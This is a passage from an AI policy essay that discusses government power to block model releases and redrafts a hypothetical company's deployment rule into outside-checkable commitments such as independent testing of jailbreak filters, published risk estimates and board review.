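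Officials can also abuse or mishandle a power to block models. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* objected that this cut allied governments off from a model important to their security. The government already had some power to block a model but no published rule for using it. Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is immature, but still prefers the government's judgment to the companies'.

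### Redrafting a permission

Suppose the imaginary chatbot company starts with the rule "Models with capability X may be deployed once safeguards Y are in place." The rule doesn't specify who decides whether a model has the capability or whether the safeguards work. The company could rewrite it as follows.

| Original words | Redraft | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| "Models with capability X" | "We will treat a model as able to give substantial help towards a biological weapon unless an outside tester has ruled this out." | Whether the tester's report exists and what it concludes |
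| "may be deployed" | "Except for testing, we will not let customers or our own staff use such a model unless" | Whether customers had access too early; with help from employees or assessors, whether staff did |
| "once safeguards Y are in place" | "a tester we neither choose nor pay has found that our filter blocks at least 99 percent of the requests in a secret test it fixed before we trained the model." | The result, the date of the test and who paid for it |
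| (nothing) | "We will publish our estimate of the remaining risk, and our reasons for accepting it, 30 days before release." | Whether the estimate came out on time, and whether other experts find it convincing |
| (nothing) | "Meeting these conditions does not approve a release. Our board will decide separately and publish the objections it received." | Whether the board made a second decision, and which objections it overrode |
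| (nothing) | "If we weaken this rule, the change will not apply to models we have already begun to train." | Whether the change came before the training |

The third row would have ruled out OpenAI's late standard for Astra, and the last row would have ruled out the late exemption for insiders that Anthropic made before it released Claude Opus 4.

The redraft also has drawbacks. A test fixed before training may miss newer kinds of jailbreak, and the company would have to hold back a useful model whose filter blocked 98.9 percent of the requests. The redraft leaves open the separate question of when the company should withdraw a model whose filter later fails.

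The company could adopt most of this wording immediately. But the third row requires a tester that the company neither chooses nor pays, and creating one would take a law or an agreement with other developers.
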